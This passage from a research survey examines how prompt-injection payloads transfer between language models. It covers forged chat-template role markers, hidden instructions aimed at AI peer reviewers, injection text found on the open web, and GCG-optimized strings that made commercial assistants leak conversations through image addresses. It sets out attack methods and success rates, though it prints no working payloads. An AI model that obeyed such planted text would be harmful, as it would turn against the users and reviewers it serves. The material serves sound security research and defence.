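This is good evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer. But training also changes how easily the student itself can be jailbroken, which changes the set of jailbreaks that count as strong, so similarity may not explain all of the gain. The result is still worrying for providers of closed models, because an attacker could build a better substitute from a model's harmless answers without sending it anything suspicious.

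The evidence that injections transfer better between similar models is correlational and mixed. Payloads from Qwen3-4B kept working on much larger Qwen3 models, but RL-Hammer's attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its robustness better than its capability did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, yet contestants succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. This suggests that post-training affects robustness, but it doesn't show that similarly trained models are vulnerable to the same payloads. A direct test would train an open model on a closed agent's harmless tool calls, then check whether this makes injections optimized on the open model work better on the closed agent.

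### Nested weaknesses and base rates

Payloads that beat robust models transfer to weaker models more often than the reverse. This may be simply because fewer attacks succeed against robust models, which produces the asymmetry whatever the payloads are like. Korgul and colleagues gave a less simple explanation, concluding from TRAP, their browser-agent benchmark, that the payloads that beat the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that beat weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues proposed something similar for their competition.

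If weaknesses are fully nested, every payload that beats the harder of two models also beats the easier one. If success on the two models is unrelated, payloads that beat the harder model succeed on the easier one at its base rate. TRAP ran every payload on every model, so its results can be compared with both predictions. Across its 15 pairs of models, 67 to 90% of the payloads that beat the harder model also beat the easier one, whereas chance would give 17 to 43%. Base rates therefore can't explain all of the overlap, but the nesting is incomplete.

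Some of the overlap between the payloads that work on different models comes from buttons, which agents clicked far more readily than links. Payloads that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1 88.8% of the time, about twice the 43.3% average for all payloads. But 77 of the 80 payloads that worked on GPT-5 used a button. If half of all cases used one, as Korgul and colleagues' alternating design suggests, DeepSeek-R1 clicked in about 61% of the button cases. The button payloads that worked on GPT-5 worked on DeepSeek-R1 88 to 92% of the time, only about one and a half times that rate. Comparing only button cases in the same way reduces the ratio for Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 4.4 to about 2.5.

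Nesting also doesn't require a deep weakness that models share. Suppose each payload has a certain strength, each model has a threshold, and a payload works when its strength exceeds the threshold. Then any payload that works on the model with the highest threshold also works on all the others, even if strength is just clear writing. Ball and colleagues found a similar pattern within single models, where some suffixes worked on many requests and some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes.

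A single scale of strength can't fully explain transfer either. Of the 80 payloads that worked on GPT-5, 21 failed on Llama 4 Maverick, an easier target overall, although Llama's limited competence and run-to-run noise may explain some of these failures. Appeals to social proof or consistency worked most often on GPT-5, while appeals to authority worked most often on DeepSeek-R1 and appeals to reciprocity on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that model families may have their own weak points, because the most successful strategies on open-weight models differed from those on GPT and Claude models.

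To separate nesting from base rates, researchers would need to run one unselected pool of payloads several times on every model and divide each transfer rate by the target's base rate. To test whether robust models also yield better payloads, they would need to compare payloads from different source models on a third model, within the same scenarios. TRAP has a suitable pool but only one full run, and the competition replays used only winning payloads.

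### Formats that belong to one model

Developers train each chat model on its own role tokens, so one model may treat a payload that imitates its tokens as authoritative, and another may treat the same payload as noise. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this by keeping the attacker's instruction the same and changing only its wrapping. The plain version put the instruction after an attention-grabbing phrase. The others used forged markers from some model's chat template to present the phrase as a system message and the instruction as a user's request, all inside a tool result.

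The table shows attack success rates on InjecAgent. Developers of the three closed models do not publish their templates, so Chang and colleagues could test those models only with the formats of open models.

| Target | Plain text | Target's own format | Other models' formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.0 to 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2% | 14.1% | 0.0 to 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.6% | 39.4% | 3.0 to 35.8% |
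| Kimi K2 | 15.6% | 67.3% | 9.7 to 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.3% | 14.0 to 40.5% |
| Grok-2 | 16.4% | 16.6% | 1.1 to 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | Unknown | 0.7 to 31.7% |
| Grok-3 | 2.3% | Unknown | 2.4 to 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | Unknown | 6.8 to 27.4% |

On GLM-4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the attack depended almost entirely on using the right format. On Llama 4 Maverick, every format from another model did worse than plain text, so an attacker who guesses the wrong format can do worse than one who uses none. But the Qwen3 and Kimi K2 formats each worked well on the other model. Formats from other models also did better on AgentDojo, where Qwen3's format raised the success rate on GPT-OSS-120B from 0.3% to 10.8%.

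Chang and colleagues attribute these differences to how similar the templates are, which they measured by comparing embeddings of each template's role markers. On Qwen3, the most similar foreign format (Kimi K2's) succeeded in 47.0% of AgentDojo cases and the least similar (Grok-2's) in 19.2%. The experiment changed the format directly, so these results show that format affects success, but the evidence that similarity explains the differences is a correlation across a handful of templates.

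Evidence from the closed models is weaker. On AgentDojo, the best format for each closed model was that of an open model from the same developer, though on Gemini 2.5 Pro that format beat Qwen3's by only 0.2 points. On InjecAgent, the best format was always another developer's. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed templates resemble popular open ones. They may be right, but their main evidence is that the attacks succeeded, so the resemblance can't also serve as independent evidence of why they succeeded.

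A payload doesn't need to copy the markers exactly. When Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the characters in each template, the attack still worked better than plain text on all three models they tested. Models apparently respond to text that only roughly resembles a role marker, which may be why formats from other models work at all.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), an earlier study of planting false chat history, found that payloads transferred much more easily. Role markers from Vicuna and OpenAI scored above 85% on its retrieval measure for every model but one. Making a model accept an invented earlier message is probably easier than making an agent act against its user, and the two studies used different models.

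Dziemian and colleagues suggest that format may also explain why fake reasoning transferred slightly worse than fake delimiters in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's replay (27% against about 30%). Chang and colleagues' results lend this some support. Adding a short piece of forged reasoning in the target's own format raised success on InjecAgent from 57.3% to 69.3% for GLM-4.5, but by less than three percentage points for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B. However, they did not test the suggestion directly by trying one model's reasoning format on another.

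## Payloads planted where the reading model is unknown

Researchers who post a preprint cannot know which chatbot, if any, a reviewer will use to assess it. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some had nevertheless hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts, using white text and microscopic type. Outside the laboratory, people usually plant payloads without knowing which model, if any, will process them, and rarely does anyone record the result.

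### Instructions to AI reviewers

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

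Seven of the papers used identical wording, and Lin thinks authors copied the text from one another rather than tailoring it. The shared text is therefore much like the static templates in benchmarks. The count is a lower bound because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording, and authors could include an instruction in the version sent for peer review and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers.

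Lin did not measure whether the text in these papers ever changed a review. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) takes up that question by testing simple injections. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) began with a small test of an instruction from the preprints, hidden in a paper as white text. The model ignored the request to leave out negatives. It wrote a positive review with a very high rating, but it did the same without the hidden text, so counting positive reviews alone would have wrongly suggested that the payload worked.

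Collu and colleagues ran their main experiments on 26 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected. According to *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), they submitted these by hand through the ordinary interfaces of commercial AI tools. This is closer to what a reviewer does than sending text straight to a model, because the product's system prompt and filters still apply.

The reviewer's request also affects whether a payload works. In Lin's informal test, the hidden instructions did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. Lin adds that payloads work better when wrapped in a model's own role markers. But an author who doesn't know the model has to guess the format, and Chang and colleagues' experiments with forged chat templates showed that a wrong guess can work worse than plain text.

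*Give a Positive Review Only* tests both fixed instructions and a more careful, iterative attack, in which a submitting author sets up a substitute AI reviewer. An attacker model rewrites the hidden instruction after each review, stopping when the substitute awards the top score of 10. Any author with access to a chatbot could do this before submitting a paper. Success on the substitute alone is not evidence that the instruction transfers to other models.

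### Injection text on the open web

The best estimate of how common payloads are on web pages comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They scanned 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, because many pages contain such phrases only to discuss them. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were instructions aimed at a model.

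These injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million, from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The site's own operator planted the text in 81% of cases, and only 2% came from users' comments and posts, so the typical injection in this archive is not an outsider's attack on a site's visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table shows the aims of the whole collection, with overlapping counts because an injection can have more than one aim.

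| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of this text resembles the cruder benchmark payloads. Ninety-nine percent of the injections tell the model to drop its current task, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. The search method explains part of this uniformity, since many of the search phrases were override commands. The search would probably have missed payloads written as ordinary content, such as the fake bills that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' study. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their figures as a lower bound on explicit injections.

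For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. It looked for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether the matching text was out of place, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to deter AI agents, including one example that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. It found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

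Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could represent many pages or very few. The security company Forcepoint published a report in the same week as Google's, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Palo Alto Networks has also described cases from its internet traffic data. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Google nor Palo Alto Networks estimated the share of pages that carry injections.

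### Real payloads on 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow these payloads. They drew 100 distinct payloads at random, took one page for each, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the raw server response, and a snapshot of the rendered page. They inspected all 5,200 outputs by hand.

| Models | Runs | Followed the payload | Pointed out the injection | Failed with an error |
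|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Five medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Three large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Across all models, the payload succeeded in 81 runs (1.6%). In six runs, the model warned about the planted text but obeyed it anyway.

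Models followed the payload in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues argue that plain text removes the clues that somebody hid the instruction, such as its position in a comment or an invisible element. Errors also lower the rates for HTML and raw responses, because long inputs overflowed some models' limits. But errors don't explain the whole difference, since leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, and snapshots rarely caused errors.

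Some payloads may never have reached the model. About half of the full collection is in HTTP headers, fields that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Of the four forms, only the raw response includes them. If the sample of 100 contained header payloads, the other three forms would have left them out, and the success rates for those forms would understate how often models follow payloads they receive.

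These are success rates for blind attackers, not transfer rates, because nobody knows which models, if any, the attackers had tried. They also can't be compared with AgentDojo's rates, because an attack on a summarizer can succeed by making it print random numbers, while AgentDojo counts only a completed harmful action. Khodayari and colleagues point out that even low rates matter when payloads stay online and many systems process them, but most of these payloads would only spoil a summary.

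### Strings carried from open models to commercial assistants

An earlier paper, *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024), did test payloads from a known source model in real products. It used a modified form of GCG to make assistants leak a user's conversation. The payload made the model collect words from the conversation and put them into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the chat interface tried to display the image, it sent the words to the attacker.

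The model has to write this address without a mistake, so Fu and colleagues gave extra weight to its opening characters. For each training conversation, the search minimized

L = −log p(full tool call | conversation, payload) − λ log p(opening of the call | conversation, payload)

where λ sets the extra weight. They started the search from a plain-language command instead of filler, and usually barred ordinary English words from the replacements. The finished strings look like garbage, although fragments of the original command survive in them.

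Fu and colleagues optimized the strings on two open models, Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and GLM-4-9B, then tested them on LeChat, Mistral's assistant, and ChatGLM, from the developers of GLM-4. In the table, "accurate" means the share of collected terms that came from the conversation or, for personal details, the share that were in fact personal details. The figure covers only runs in which the model wrote a valid address.

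| Product | Payload collects | Valid address, source model | Valid address, product | Accurate, source model | Accurate, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat | Keywords | 90.0% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| ChatGLM | Keywords | 89.6% | 99.0% | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| LeChat | Personal details | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| ChatGLM | Personal details, first string | 92.0% | 96.0% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
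| ChatGLM | Personal details, second string | 90.1% | 92.0% | 39.3% | 34.7% |

The abstract of the paper's first version claims a success rate of nearly 80% on LeChat. That matches the string's 79.8% accuracy on the local model, but its accuracy on LeChat was 70.4%.

The first string for extracting personal details shows that an attack can partly transfer. It made ChatGLM contact the attacker's server in 96% of conversations, but ChatGLM only ever sent a piece of the payload itself. Counting tool calls alone would have missed this failure.

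For personal details, Fu and colleagues also tried a plain command on both products. It produced a valid address in 44% of conversations on LeChat and 40% on ChatGLM, so optimization more than doubled the rate. Daily message limits kept them from running this comparison for keywords. They tried each string once per conversation, and the tests on personal details used only 25 conversations.

The transfer was also between models expected to be similar. Fu and colleagues chose products whose developers had released open models from the same family, and set LeChat to use Nemo. They did not know the exact weights behind either product, but thought it reasonable to assume that these were close to the open releases. They later suspected that ChatGLM ran a much larger and quite different model, because one string extracted 63% of the personal details present there, compared with 17% on GLM-4-9B.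 They warn that transfer to products with no similar open model may be impossible.

They also entered the strings as the user's own message, as though the victim had copied a prompt from an online marketplace. Instruction hierarchy training would offer little protection there, since it teaches models to obey the user. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same strings would work in a web page or an email.

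Fu and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Four days later Mistral stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside addresses, and the researchers confirmed that the attack no longer leaked data. They contacted ChatGLM's developers on 18 September, but those developers had only begun working on the problem when the paper appeared in October. Mistral's fix changed the software around the model, so the model may have kept writing the image address with no effect.

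### From a planted payload to an outcome

A payload may therefore fail on a product because of the software rather than the model. Meta's assistant removed every web address its model generated, so Fu and colleagues had to build their own agent to test Llama 3.1. Product software can also make injection easier, for example by reducing a page to plain text before the model processes it.

Neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Google reports a live assistant obeying text on a page, but the owners of some pages may have better evidence. Of the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected, 598 are traps that tell a visiting agent to do something revealing, such as requesting a particular address. One example also tells the agent to include its model's name and the answer to a sum. If an agent complied, the owner's server would log the request, along with whatever name the model gave. Owners still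 couldn't calculate a success rate from the logs, because they can't always tell which of their other visitors were language models.

Lin suggests that journals do something similar by hiding a harmless instruction that makes a model replace certain letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, then searching submitted reviews for those characters. Finding them in a review would link it to the planted instruction, provided the reviewer pasted the model's text without retyping it.

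Any rate measured on a product also applies only to the version in use that day. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem a company can solve once and move on from. Planted text changes much more slowly than the products. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages, 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Several generations of models may therefore read the same text, including some that didn't exist when it was written. Khodayari and colleagues have published the strings without the page addresses, so other researchers can test them on each new model.
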